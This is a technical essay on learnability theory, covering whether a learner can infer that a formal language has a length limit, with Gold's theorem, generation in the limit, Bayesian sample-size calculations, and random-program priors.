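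Johnson argues that the theorem's proof covers every function from examples to guesses, including functions with strong biases or poor memories. A learner therefore cannot escape the theorem by preferring simple hypotheses or by attending to sentences that fail to appear. Other authors had taken the theorem to be about one unrealistic learner, with no biases and unlimited memory, that tests every possible grammar.

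Johnson's own objection to using the theorem in psychology is that its standard of success doesn't fit children. Gold's learner may take any finite amount of time but must succeed on every text, however strange. Children learn within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate he cites, and they need to succeed only approximately and only in normal surroundings. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no trouble for actual calculators.

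This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the theorem that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. But it doesn't defend the learner that takes the simplest consistent hypothesis, because for almost every limited language that learner fails on every text, not just strange ones.

### Generating strings without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's texts but changed the task. After each string, the learner must produce a string from the target language that has not yet appeared. It generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, all its outputs are valid. They proved that a single algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

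Suppose the candidates are all the arithmetic progressions of integers, some of which run in one direction and some in both. If 4 and 7 have appeared, 10 is a safe output, because the step of any progression containing both numbers must divide 3. The learner can continue with 13 and 16 without finding out where the progression starts, or whether it has a start.

In general, the candidates consistent with the text may share no unseen string, so the algorithm needs another way to find a safe one. At step t it looks at the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a string already seen in the text. A remaining language is critical if it lies inside every remaining language earlier on the list, so the critical languages form a chain, each inside the one before. Only finitely many languages precede the target, and any of them that does not contain the whole target lacks some string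 that will eventually appear in the text. Once these have been discarded, the target is critical and stays so. Every later critical language lies inside it, so the algorithm can safely generate from the last one in the chain.

A learner that generates from the first consistent language on the list could get stuck on one that is too large. If the list is ordered by description length, a learner that picks the simplest consistent hypothesis can make this mistake.

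Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that every candidate language is infinite, because a learner cannot keep producing new strings from a finite one. Their theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a language has a length limit. The definition that Kalavasis and colleagues use allows finite languages by requiring nothing more of the learner once no unseen strings remain. But every learner then succeeds on every finite language, because the text eventually presents all its strings. A learner that always adds one a to the longest string so far meets this definition for every limit N and for the unlimited language, without ever having to decide between them.

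### Coverage and random examples

A generator's output may be valid but cover very little of the target language. In *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a generator of English that only adds another "very" to the same sentence. Kalavasis and colleagues asked when a learner's possible outputs can be exactly the unseen strings of the target. They proved that, for a broad family of generators that includes all models that write one token at a time, this is as hard as identifying the target. One can test whether such a generator can produce a given string, and if its coverage were perfect, the test would show whether each unseen string belongs to the target, which a text does not.

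A learner can cover part of the target language for every countable list of languages. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, put the target's strings in a fixed order and measure the share of the first n that the learner produces. In the long run, their algorithm keeps this share at one half or more, apart from shortfalls that shrink to zero. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more, because whoever writes the text can keep taking the earliest unused string. Cai and colleagues raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for a learner that makes random choices against a text fixed in advance. These shares are averages over long stretches of the order. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that, for some classes, every learner whose output is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions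 of the target thinly covered.

Choosing the examples at random, so that no one can order them to mislead the learner, does not remove the problem Gold found. Kalavasis and colleagues studied independent draws from an unknown distribution that gives every string of the target language some probability. If a class of languages meets Angluin's condition, the chance of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples. If it does not, for every learner there is some distribution on which the chance of a wrong guess does not fall to zero. The class that contains a language of strings of a's for each maximum length, plus the language with no maximum, fails Angluin's condition.

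Gold's proof suggests why. A distribution over the unlimited language can make strings of more than N a's so rare that a sample of a given size will probably contain none. A learner that gets limited languages right will then probably guess a limit. The same distribution can cause this error again at ever larger sample sizes, with ever longer strings. Random draws help only if the learner also knows something about how the probabilities behave, as in the positive results of Horning (1969) and Angluin (1988).

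In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) drop the assumption that the data fit one of the candidate languages exactly. Under their weaker criterion, the learner must choose a language that covers as much of the data's distribution as any candidate can. For strings of a's, the language with no length limit always meets this criterion, because there is no penalty for including strings that never occur. A stricter version also requires that no smaller candidate within the chosen language covers as much. Their learner achieves this almost exponentially fast if one of the best-covering languages has a telltale among the strings that can occur. For strings of a's, that guarantee applies only if their length has a limit.

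## Strings of a's with a length limit: how many samples rule out longer strings

A learner can infer a length limit from random examples if it knows how rare long strings would be without the limit. For strings of a's, a short calculation gives the number of examples it needs.

Suppose that the two-state machine for strings of a's stops after each a with probability q. It produces a string of exactly n a's with probability

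```
P(n) = q(1−q)^(n−1)
```

This is a geometric distribution. To write more than N a's, the machine has to carry on N times in a row, so the tail probability is

```
e = (1−q)^N
```

The limited hypothesis gives these longer strings probability zero. Each string within the limit is 1/(1 − e) times as probable as it was without a limit, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

Let D be the cost of the limit in bits. Before any data, a simplicity prior makes the unlimited language 2^D times as probable as the limited one. Each string of N a's or fewer multiplies these odds by 1 − e. After m such strings and none longer,

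```
odds for the unlimited language = 2^D × (1−e)^m
log2 odds = D + m log2(1−e)
```

The logarithm of 1 − e is negative, so each string lowers D slightly. A single string of more than N a's would rule out the limited hypothesis, which gives such a string probability zero.

The two hypotheses are equally probable when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

```
m = D / (−log2(1−e)) ≈ 0.69 D/e
```

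The approximation works for small e because −log2(1−e) is then close to e/0.69, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Under the unlimited hypothesis, m strings should include about m × e that are longer than N. At break-even, this expected number is 0.69D. If a limit takes ten extra bits to state, it becomes the better hypothesis once about seven longer strings were expected and none has appeared.

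The extra bits needed to state the limit also make the learner less likely to infer a limit that doesn't exist. If the language is really unlimited, the chance of reaching the break-even point for a given N without seeing a longer string is (1−e)^m, which equals 2^(−D) at that point. If the limit takes ten extra bits to state, this chance is 1 in 1,024.

### Limits of five, ten and twenty

Suppose that q is 1/2 and that encoding a limit of N takes three bits to say that there is a limit, plus the bits needed to write N. The Elias gamma code, a standard code for whole numbers, writes N in binary and puts one zero in front for every binary digit after the first. A reader can count the zeros to work out how many digits follow. Ten is 1010 in binary, so its codeword is 0001010, and a limit of ten takes 3 + 7 = 10 bits.

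| Limit N | Cost D | Tail probability e | Break-even sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 bits | 1/32 | about 175 |
| 10 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | about 7,100 |
| 20 | 12 bits | 1/1,048,576 | about 8.7 million |

The required sample grows with the limit almost entirely because longer strings are rarer. A limit of ten takes only two more bits to state than a limit of five, but strings beyond it are 32 times rarer, so ruling them out takes about 40 times as many samples. Doubling the limit again makes longer strings another 1,024 times rarer. The number of bits D needed to state the limit matters much less, because the sample size is only proportional to it. If a notation needs ten times as many bits, as finite-state machines easily can, the required sample is ten times as large.

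Break-even is also a stricter standard than an ordinary significance test. If the language is unlimited, the chance that a sample of 3,067 strings contains none longer than ten a's is just under 5%, so a test at the usual threshold would reject the unlimited language. The Bayesian learner, which started with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the unlimited language, still favours it by about 51 to 1 after the same sample. The odds keep shifting at the same rate after break-even and reach 1,024 to 1 in favour of the limit at about 14,200 strings.

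These figures assume that the learner knows q. A learner that has to estimate q can make the unlimited rule fit better by raising q slightly, which makes long strings less likely. This matters more for low limits. The break-even sample size rises from about 175 to about 225 for a limit of five, but by less than 3% for a limit of ten.

The number of strings needed also depends on how the limit works. Suppose the machine always stops after the tenth a, instead of spreading the tail probability over all the allowed strings. Strings of one to nine a's then have the same probability as they would without a limit, and strings of exactly ten become twice as probable. Only strings of ten are evidence for the limit, and each provides one bit. The learner needs ten of them to cancel the ten-bit penalty. They occur about once in 512 strings, so this takes about 5,120 strings on average, fewer than when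 the tail probability is spread out.

### Sources that produce more long strings

The learner needs far fewer samples if long strings would be common without a limit. For example, a machine that has no limit and stops with probability 1/10 after each a writes ten a's on average, and more than a third of its strings have over ten. Seventeen strings with at most ten a's each are enough to establish the limit.

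Some distributions have a tail that shrinks much more slowly than any geometric one. An example is

```
P(n) = 1/(n(n+1))
```

Here half the strings have one a, a sixth have two and a twelfth have three. The probability of more than N a's is 1/(N+1), so one string in 11 has more than ten and one in 21 has more than twenty. Ruling out longer strings takes about 73 samples for a limit of ten and about 171 for a limit of twenty. Doubling the limit from ten to twenty roughly halves the tail, whereas with q = 1/2 it made the tail about a thousand times smaller. The tail shrinks so slowly that the average length of an unlimited string is infinite.

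In these examples the limited source is a cut-off version of the unlimited one. Fewer strings are needed to support the limit if their lengths also fit the unlimited rule poorly. Suppose that every length from one to ten is equally common. The best-fitting geometric rule has the same average length, 5.5, so its stopping probability is 1/5.5, or about 0.18. Encoding a string with this rule takes 3.76 bits on average, while a rule that spreads probability evenly over the ten lengths takes log2 10, or 3.32 bits. The difference is 0.44 bits per string, so it takes about 23 strings on average to offset the ten bits that the limit adds to the grammar.

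A little under half of this difference comes from the tail, because the geometric rule gives 13% of its probability to strings of more than ten a's. The rest comes from lengths within the limit, where the rule wrongly predicts that single a's will be about six times as common as strings of ten. The figure of 23 is an average because the evidence now depends on which lengths are sampled. Strings of one to three a's favour the geometric rule, while longer ones favour the limit.

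An unlimited language could still fit the samples well if its rule gave equal probability to each length up to ten and little probability to longer strings. But that rule also has to state the number ten, so it is no longer much simpler than a rule that limits the length to ten.

### From a list to a loop to a limit

With very little data, the best hypothesis is a bare list of the strings, because it is shorter than any rule, limited or unlimited. *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction* (Stolcke and Omohundro, 1994) describes a program that starts with such a list, in the form of a finite-state machine with probabilities, where each string in the sample has its own path. The program then merges pairs of states as long as this raises the posterior probability.

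Their example has two strings, ab and abab, drawn from the language of one or more repetitions of ab. This is the language of a's with ab in place of each a. A machine that simply lists the two strings gives each probability 1/2, so the likelihood of the sample is 1/4. Some merges make the machine smaller without changing the likelihood. One further merge creates a loop that lets the machine repeat ab without limit. The sample contains three ab's, two of which end a string, so the best-fitting loop stops with probability 2/3. It gives ab probability 2/3 and abab probability 2/9, and the likelihood falls to 4/27. Going from two strings to infinitely many therefore lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.75 bits. One more merge gives a machine that writes a's and b's in any order, and the likelihood falls to 1/2,916.

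Only the prior favours the loop, and Stolcke and Omohundro suggest basing it on the length of a list of a machine's transitions and symbols. In a simple code of this kind, each transition in a machine with s states takes log2(s + 1) bits, because it can lead to any state or to the end. Each symbol that a state can write takes log2 3 bits. The totals below for the two strings leave out the bits for the probabilities.

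| Machine | Description | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate path for each string, six states | 32.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| The same two strings with shared states, four states | 20.3 | 2.0 | 22.3 |
| ab repeated without limit, two states | 9.5 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| a's and b's in any order, one state | 6.2 | 11.5 | 17.7 |

For the two strings, the loop takes ten fewer bits than the best machine that can write only those two. For the single string ab, the loop takes more bits, at least 9.5 compared with 7.9 for a machine that can write only ab.

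More data can change the learner's choice again. Suppose the sample grows, with equal numbers of ab and abab and nothing longer. Each pair of strings takes 0.75 more bits to encode with the loop than with the four-state machine. The four-state machine's description is 10.8 bits longer, so the learner prefers that machine once the sample has fifteen strings of each kind. The machine allows at most two repetitions of ab, so the learner has now inferred a length limit.

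In a case this small, the limited language and the list contain the same strings. As the limit rises, the list takes many more bits to describe than the limit does. Writing out the lengths one to ten in the Elias gamma code takes 48 bits, while adding a limit of ten to the rule takes ten. The learner therefore moves from the list to the unlimited rule, and then to the limited rule if there is a limit and the sample is large enough to show it. If there is no limit, longer strings keep appearing and the learner keeps the unlimited rule.

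A shorter paper by Stolcke and Omohundro, *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging*, extends the method to context-free grammars and tests it on eight small languages from earlier work. Each sample had 50 strings, of which 5 to 25 were distinct. The program found the target grammar every time. Seven of the targets were infinite, including balanced parentheses and strings with an even number of a's. The eighth, a fragment of English with sentences such as "he is here", was finite, and its grammar had no recursive rule. The program therefore infers an infinite language only when the sample shows a repeating pattern within strings. The experiment could reveal little about limits on repetition, because with q = 1/2 even a limit of five requires a sample more than three times as large.

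Similarly, children often apply a rule too widely at first and later learn its exceptions. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, use the same kind of break-even calculation to estimate when children should learn an exception. For example, English speakers say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store". A grammar that rules out "gonna" before a place saves bits every time "going to" occurs there, because it does not have to record whether the speaker shortened the phrase. Dividing the extra bits needed to state the restriction by the bits saved per occurrence gives the number of occurrences a learner needs. Dividing that number by the occurrences per year gives the learning time in years.

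The estimated time to learn each of 15 English restrictions ranges from a few years to 3,800 years for the limits on shortening "want to". As with strings of a's, an absence is stronger evidence if the missing form should have been common. "Give" appears more often in "gave the hospital money" than in "gave money to the hospital", so a learner should soon notice that nobody says "donated the hospital money". The estimates also depend on the code. Hsu and colleagues assumed a grammar with 100,000 symbols, and with 200 symbols all the times would be roughly half as long, so they trust the order of the restrictions more than the absolute times. The 200 adults who judged sentences tended to feel a restriction more strongly if it should be easier to learn, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 for two sets of sentences. The correlations with plain frequency were 0.43 and 0.38, which were not statistically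 significant.

### The size principle

Random examples give an advantage to the smaller of two hypotheses, which psychologists call the size principle. Navarro and colleagues trace this way of scoring hypotheses to 2001 work by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths.

A standard illustration is the number game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and guess which others belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 2 and 8, which are even numbers and also powers of two. The range contains 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so each example is about eight times as probable if the concept is powers of two than if it is even numbers. Together, the two examples favour powers of two by about 69 to 1. The effect seems to extend beyond numbers. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size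 principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle on varied datasets and found broad support for it.

When one of the languages is infinite, the strength of each string's evidence depends on how much of that language's probability falls outside the smaller language. With q = 1/2 and a limit of ten, this share is less than a thousandth, and each string of ten or fewer a's favours the limit by a factor of only 1.001. If the lengths were instead spread evenly up to either ten or twenty, each such string would double the odds for the lower limit. The size principle still applies to the infinite language, but it takes thousands of strings to have the effect that two numbers have in the number game.

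### Strings that are not random draws

The size principle applies only if the examples are drawn from the language. Under weak sampling, both hypotheses give the sample the same likelihood, so the term m log2(1−e) disappears from the formula and the log odds stay at D. For a limit of ten, the learner still favours the unlimited language by 1,024 to 1 after a billion strings, the same odds as at the start.

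Draws that depend on one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent draws. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone who has tried four beers and found them all to be between 4.5% and 4.6% alcohol. If treated as independent draws, the four suggest that all beers are between 4% and 5%. But two were the same brand, and all were Australian beers that bars often serve together, so a Belgian beer at 8.5% should not be very surprising. Likewise, 7,100 strings of a's from a source that often repeats itself may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent draws, in which case the learner would still strongly favor the unlimited language.

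### Rejected strings, questions and direct statements

A learner with labelled data does not need to know how the strings were chosen. One reliable report that a string of eleven a's is outside the language reduces the probability of the unlimited language to zero. Without such a report, and with q = 1/2, it takes about 7,100 random strings just to make the language with a limit of ten as probable as the unlimited one.

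The rejection does not prove that there is a limit, however, because "any number of a's except eleven" also fits. In the code used above, saying that there is an exception takes three bits and writing the number eleven takes seven, the same total as for "at most ten". If the learner has seen a string of ten a's, which rules out any lower limit, the two hypotheses are tied.

A second rejected length breaks the tie. If the string of 12 a's is also outside the language, the list of exceptions needs another seven bits and the limit needs none, so the limit leads by 128 to 1. A third rejected length raises this to more than 16,000 to 1. The learner might also consider a gap, such as "no strings of 11 to 13 a's", which takes only two numbers to describe, however wide it is. Rejected lengths that are far apart are better evidence against a gap. If strings of 11, 50 and 1,000 a's are all outside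 the language, the gap has to reach at least 1,000, a number that takes 19 bits to write.

A learner that can choose which strings to ask about needs very few questions. Suppose it knows that one a is allowed and that the language has either a single length limit or none. It can start by asking about two a's, double the length until the answer is no, and then repeatedly halve the remaining range. For a limit of ten, the answers are yes to 2, 4 and 8, no to 16 and 12, yes to 10 and no to 11, for a total of seven questions. A limit of twenty takes nine questions, compared with 8.7 million random strings.

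Seven and nine are also the lengths of the Elias gamma codewords for ten and twenty, because the answers to the questions form the codeword. The doubling questions find the number of binary digits, and the halving questions find the digits. If the language has no limit, the answer is always yes and the doubling never ends. Each yes rules out more limits, but no finite number of yeses proves that the language is unlimited.

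Random samples can replace some of these questions. Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, divide the inference from absence into two steps. First, if a string does not occur in n samples, its probability is probably below about 1/n. Second, to conclude that the string is outside the language, the learner needs to know that its probability would be higher if it were in the language. Without such a lower bound, the string could be in the language but very rare.

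Under the geometric rule with q = 1/2 and no length limit, a string of exactly eleven a's has probability 1/2,048, so about 6,100 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one. For a string of thirty a's, the same chance requires more than three billion samples. Clark and Lappin conclude that, in general, a learner can find out in this way only about strings that would be frequent if they were grammatical. A learner that can ask whether a string is grammatical can test thirty a's as easily as eleven.

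Someone who knows the language can also state the limit. "No string has more than ten a's" takes ten bits in the code above, the same ten bits that the limited hypothesis was missing. If the speaker is certain to be right, this statement rules out longer strings without any examples.

A speaker who sometimes invents limits can still convince the learner. Suppose that the speaker always states a real limit correctly but invents one 1% of the time when there is none. If the speaker picks invented limits with the probabilities implied by the Elias gamma code, only one in 128 will be ten. The statement "at most ten" is then 12,800 times as probable if that limit is real as it is if there is no limit. The prior odds against the limit were 1,024 to 1, so the learner ends up favouring it by 12.5 to 1. The improbability of the particular number cancels out, so the likelihood ratio of 100 for stating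 any limit only has to outweigh the three bits for there being a limit at all, a factor of 8.

### Errors in labels and samples

Labels can also be wrong. If 1% of them are, independently of one another, a string of eleven a's labelled "outside" favours the limit of ten by 99 to 1, or 6.6 bits, but no longer eliminates the unlimited language. This is less than the ten bits that the limit adds to the grammar, so the learner needs a second rejected string. With an error rate of 10%, each rejection provides only 3.2 bits, so the learner needs four.

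Repeating the question helps only if the errors are independent. A listener who loses count after ten a's might reject every longer string in either language, so the learner finds out only about the listener's memory, no matter how many strings the listener rejects.

Errors in positive data instead count as evidence against the limit. In clean data, one string of eleven a's refutes a limit of ten. Clark and Lappin point out that the speech children hear is not perfectly clean, since it includes slips of the tongue, songs, poetry and other children's mistakes. A learner that allowed no errors would have to drop a correct limit the first time an error produced a longer string.

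Suppose that a speaker who follows a limit of ten forgets it for one string in a hundred, and that the learner knows this. A string of more than ten a's is then 100 times as probable under the unlimited hypothesis, so one such string adds 6.6 bits to the odds in favour of that hypothesis. If the sample contains one, the break-even size rises from about 7,200 strings to about 11,900. In a sample of that size, the unlimited rule predicts between eleven and twelve long strings, so a slip explains the single one observed just as well as the unlimited rule does. Because one long string no longer decides the question, the learner has to compare how often long strings appear with how often the unlimited rule predicts them.

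### Limits far above every observed length

With q = 1/2, the highest limit that a sample can establish rises by only about ten a's for every thousandfold increase in the data. A million strings can establish a limit of at most 16, and a billion can establish a limit of at most 26.

A limit of 1,000 is too high for any sample that a learner could collect to reveal. Encoding the limit takes 22 extra bits, so the prior favours the unlimited language by about four million to one. The tail probability is 2^(−1,000), and the break-even sample is more than 10^302 strings. In any sample of feasible size, the two hypotheses have practically identical likelihoods, so the data barely change the prior odds. The learner can be very confident that there is no limit of 1,000, but its confidence comes entirely from the code it uses to write hypotheses.

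A length limit is hard to establish because long strings are rare, not because the limit is a large number. Under the distribution with the slow tail, a limit of 1,000 would take about 15,300 samples to establish, roughly twice as many as a limit of ten takes with q = 1/2. A learner that can ask questions needs to ask only whether 1,001 a's are allowed. If a learner sees only short random strings, each limit well above the longest of them keeps its original odds against the unlimited language, and so do all such limits combined.

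## Languages drawn from random programs: how total probability moves to the infinite

A learner that has seen a string of sixteen a's can discard every length limit below sixteen. The odds between each remaining limit and the unlimited language stay the same, but fewer finite languages remain, so their combined probability falls. Piantadosi and Fedorenko (2017), in *Infinitely productive language can arise from chance under communicative pressure*, proved a general version of this result for languages specified by random computer programs. They used it to suggest how human language could have become infinite.

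### Choosing a program by coin flips

In this model, a program specifies a language by outputting yes or no for every string, depending on whether the string belongs to the language. If a fair coin decides each bit, a program p of l(p) bits has a probability proportional to 2^(−l(p)), which is the simplicity prior again. No program is the beginning of a longer one, so the values 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1. The model excludes programs that never give an output for some strings and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

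Piantadosi and Fedorenko use coin flips to represent complete uncertainty about the program, and acknowledge that this builds in a preference for short programs. The probability of an infinite language is the sum of the probabilities of all programs that accept infinitely many strings. No procedure can compute this sum, but one can prove how the probability changes with new information.

### Learning that the program is long

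Suppose that a learner knows only that the program has more than k bits. Theorem 1 states that there is a number ε between 0 and 1/2 such that, for every k,

```
ε < P(infinite | l(p) > k) < 1 − ε
```

However long the program, the learner can never become nearly certain either way.

The proof adds short pieces of code, or wrappers, to existing programs. One wrapper turns a program for an infinite language into one that accepts only finitely many of its strings, such as those of at most five symbols. If the wrapper takes t bits, the new program has 2^(−t) times the probability of the old one. Different programs remain different after wrapping, because each wrapped program contains the original, so the finite languages have at least 2^(−t) times the total probability of the infinite ones.

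Another wrapper, of r bits, reverses every answer. It turns a finite language into the set of all strings outside that language, which is infinite. The infinite languages therefore have at least 2^(−r) times the total probability of the finite ones. Together, for programs of more than k bits,

```
2^(−r) ≤ P(infinite) / P(finite) ≤ 2^t
```

If each wrapper takes ten bits, the infinite share is between 1/1,025 and 1,024/1,025. Piantadosi and Fedorenko suggest that a few bits may be enough to reverse the answers. If each wrapper takes only three bits, the infinite share is at least 1/9.

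The programming language determines where the share falls within these bounds. If the first bit of every program determines whether to reverse its answers, each program for a finite language can be matched with one of the same length for an infinite language, so the infinite share is at least half. In another programming language, every program might start with seven extra bits and accept only strings of up to five symbols unless all seven bits are zero. At least 127/128 of the probability then goes to finite languages. Both designs can express every language that ordinary programs can, using programs a few bits longer.

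The theorem also does not show that the share approaches a limit as programs get longer. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) proved in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that a similar quantity, the fraction of programs of up to n bits that eventually halt, has no limit as n grows.

Piantadosi and Fedorenko conclude that a more complex grammar or cognitive system would not be enough to make a language infinite. Their proof supports this only if complexity means program length. There are 63 binary strings of five symbols or fewer, including the empty string, so 63 bits can record which of them belong to a language. A million-bit program inside the truncating wrapper therefore specifies a language that a very short program could also specify. The proof does not cover languages whose shortest program is long.

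### Learning that the language is large

Theorem 2 concerns a learner who knows that the language has more than B strings. Let I be the prior probability that the language is infinite, and F(B) the prior probability that it is finite but has more than B strings. By the definition of conditional probability,

```
P(infinite | more than B) = P(infinite and more than B) / P(more than B)
                          = I / (I + F(B))
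                          → 1 as B grows
```

The last line holds because F(B) tends to zero. Each finite language stops contributing to F(B) once B reaches its size, and the total probability of all finite languages is at most 1.

The proof does not use description length. As Piantadosi and Fedorenko point out, it works for a huge range of priors, as long as I is greater than zero. Suppose a learner gives all infinite languages together a probability of one in a million. If it gives finite languages with n strings a total probability of about 1/(n(n+1)), then F(B) is about 1/(B+1), and infinite languages become more probable than the remaining finite ones once the language is known to have more than about a million strings. If the probability instead halves with each extra string, this happens at twenty strings. A preference for simplicity affects the starting odds and the speed of the shift,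 but under every such prior, probability shifts toward infinite languages, because learning that a language has more than B strings can rule out only finite ones.

If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes a learner that considers every proportion of black ravens equally likely. The hypothesis that exactly 100% are black then has probability zero, and it stays there however many black ravens the learner sees. If the learner instead gives this hypothesis half of the prior and spreads the other half evenly over all proportions, its probability after n black ravens is (n+1)/(n+2), which reaches 99% at 98 ravens. Similarly, a learner that gave infinite languages zero prior probability would respond to longer and longer strings only by raising its limit on string length.

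### The limits that survive one long string

A learner seldom finds out how many strings a language has, but one string of n symbols rules out every length limit below n. Suppose the only candidates are a rule with no length limit and the same rule with each possible limit. As in the calculations for strings of a's, encoding a limit takes three bits plus the Elias gamma codeword for its value.

The probabilities that this code implies for the whole numbers add up to 1, so all the limits together start with 2^(−3), or 1/8, of the unlimited rule's weight. There are 2^j numbers from 2^j to 2^(j+1) − 1, and each has a codeword of 2j + 1 bits, so this group has a total probability of 2^(−j−1). Adding up this group and all later ones gives 2^(−j). When n is a power of two, the limits of n or more therefore have a total weight of

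```
1/8 × 1/n = 1/(8n)
```

| Longest string seen | Weight of surviving limits (unlimited rule = 1) | Finite share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 11% |
| 4 | 1/32 | 3% |
| 16 | 1/128 | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 1/8,192 | 0.01% |

A string of sixteen symbols thus reduces the finite languages' share of the probability from 1/9 to 1/129. The limit of sixteen has only 1/4,096 of the unlimited rule's weight, so a learner that compared only these two would underestimate the finite languages' total weight by a factor of 32.

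These figures and both theorems leave out the likelihood, so they apply to a learner under weak sampling. If the strings are random draws, the likelihood can favour a finite language enough to reverse the result. Suppose the machine stops after each a with probability 1/2, and the longest string in the sample has sixteen a's. In a sample of 65,536 strings, the unlimited machine's longest string would be about that long, and including the likelihood raises the finite share only from 0.78% to 0.85%. In a sample of a million strings, the absence of anything longer favours the finite languages by about 1,000 to 1, and nearly all of their probability goes to the language with a limit of sixteen.

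### Limits that no string can reach

With the Elias gamma code, doubling the length of the string roughly halves the weight left on the limits. Under the prior over all programs, the finite share still tends to zero, but much more slowly. A limit of N adds about as many bits as its Kolmogorov complexity K(N), so its relative weight is about 2^(−K(N)). Hutter notes that this is at most 1/N for most numbers. The decline is slow because of the exceptions, enormous numbers with very short programs.

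The best-known examples come from Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with a given number of states can take from a blank tape before it halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the maximum for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. Its computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

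One more state makes the number far larger. According to *BB(6)*, a page from bbchallenge, the online collaboration behind that proof, a contributor called mxdys found a six-state machine in June 2025 that halts only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each one the exponent of the ten below it, so 10↑↑3 is already a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The machine's table has only twelve entries with 28 possibilities each, so 58 bits are enough to specify it.

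A program can use this running time as a length limit without writing the number out. Given a string of n symbols, it runs the machine for n steps and rejects the string if the machine has halted by then. Suppose this program is 100 bits long, including the instructions for running the machine. With the Elias gamma code, the total weight of all surviving limits falls to 2^(−100) when the learner sees a string of about 1.6 × 10^29 symbols. Under the prior over programs, this one limit keeps a weight of at least 2^(−100) until the learner sees a string whose length exceeds the machine's running time.

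The same idea shows that the surviving weight shrinks more slowly than any computable function. Let f be a computable function that decreases steadily to zero, as slowly as one likes. For each k, a program can search for the first number at which f is below 2^(−k). Call this number N(k). The program needs a fixed number of bits, c, for the search and for computing f, plus at most 2 log2 k + 1 bits to state k. A limit of N(k) therefore has a weight of at least

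```
2^(−c) / (2k²)
```

A string longer than N(k−1) but no longer than N(k) does not rule out this limit, although f has already fallen below 2^(−(k−1)). For large enough k, the weight of this limit alone exceeds f, so the total weight does too. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (Bauwens, 2013) states the general result for sums that if a computable series of non-negative terms has a finite total, its tail after any point is at most a constant times the corresponding tail of the sum of 2^(−K(i)).

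A learner therefore cannot compute how long a string it needs to bring the surviving weight below 2^(−m). *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) shows that the length must be at least the largest number that a program of m bits or fewer can output. Apart from a constant added to m, this number matches the longest running time of any halting program of that size. In practice the slow decline makes little difference to the learner's predictions, because the finite languages that survive longest have length limits far above the length of any string it could encounter.

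The limit program also shows why no procedure can compute the infinite share exactly. If its Turing machine never halts, the program rejects nothing, and the language is infinite. A general test for finite languages would reveal whether any given machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, as Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts. At the end of October 2026, bbchallenge listed 1,303 undecided six-state machines. Each gives a short program for strings of a's whose language nobody has shown to be finite or infinite. Probabilistic arguments suggest that a machine called Antihydra never halts, but proving this would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeated arithmetic steps.

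### Huybregts's objection and the evolution of language

Piantadosi and Fedorenko apply Theorem 2 to human evolution. If our ancestors benefited from having more signals, their brains could in principle carry out any computation, and chance determined everything else, their language would probably be infinite even without a separate adaptation for syntax. Piantadosi and Fedorenko point out that a four-year-old knows about 5,000 words, while other animals learn hundreds at most, and that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain.

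Huybregts (2019), in *Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach*, replies that there is nothing here for communication to explain. In his view, any procedure that generates sentences is infinitely productive by default, and only a limit would need an explanation. He compares a grammar of two rules for all strings of a's with one of nine rules for strings of up to five. This is Chomsky's simplicity argument again, and the size of the gap again depends on the notation. A context-free grammar can impose the same limit with three rules, the last of which deletes A:

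```
S → a A A A A
A → a
A → (nothing)
```

A procedure also need not be infinitely productive, since a program that accepts three strings and rejects all others still computes a function. Huybregts himself describes a grammar that has a recursive rule for nested prepositional phrases but can complete only two phrases, "emerge behind curtains" and "emerge from behind curtains". He takes this to show that recursion is a property of the procedure, not of its output. Piantadosi and Fedorenko define a language by its strings, so they would count this language as finite.

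Huybregts also calls Theorem 2 incoherent, because adding signals to a finite language never makes it infinite. He writes that the jump to infinity is no smaller from 999,999,999 than from nine. This is true of sets, but the theorem does not require any language to grow. B describes what the learner knows about a language, and only the probability approaches a limit. In the example above, a string of sixteen symbols lowered the finite share to 0.8% without changing any of the languages. Huybregts is also right that the probability of a large finite language never reaches zero, but this is consistent with the theorem.

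His argument does not rule out gradual evolution either, because a small change to a program can have an unlimited effect on its language. For example, deleting the condition `len(s) <= 10**100` from the parity program makes its language infinite. But Theorem 2 gives no reason to expect evolution to make such a change. It compares shares of all possible programs, as if every increase in the number of signals came with a newly drawn program. Evolution modifies an existing program, and a species could keep adding words to a finite list.

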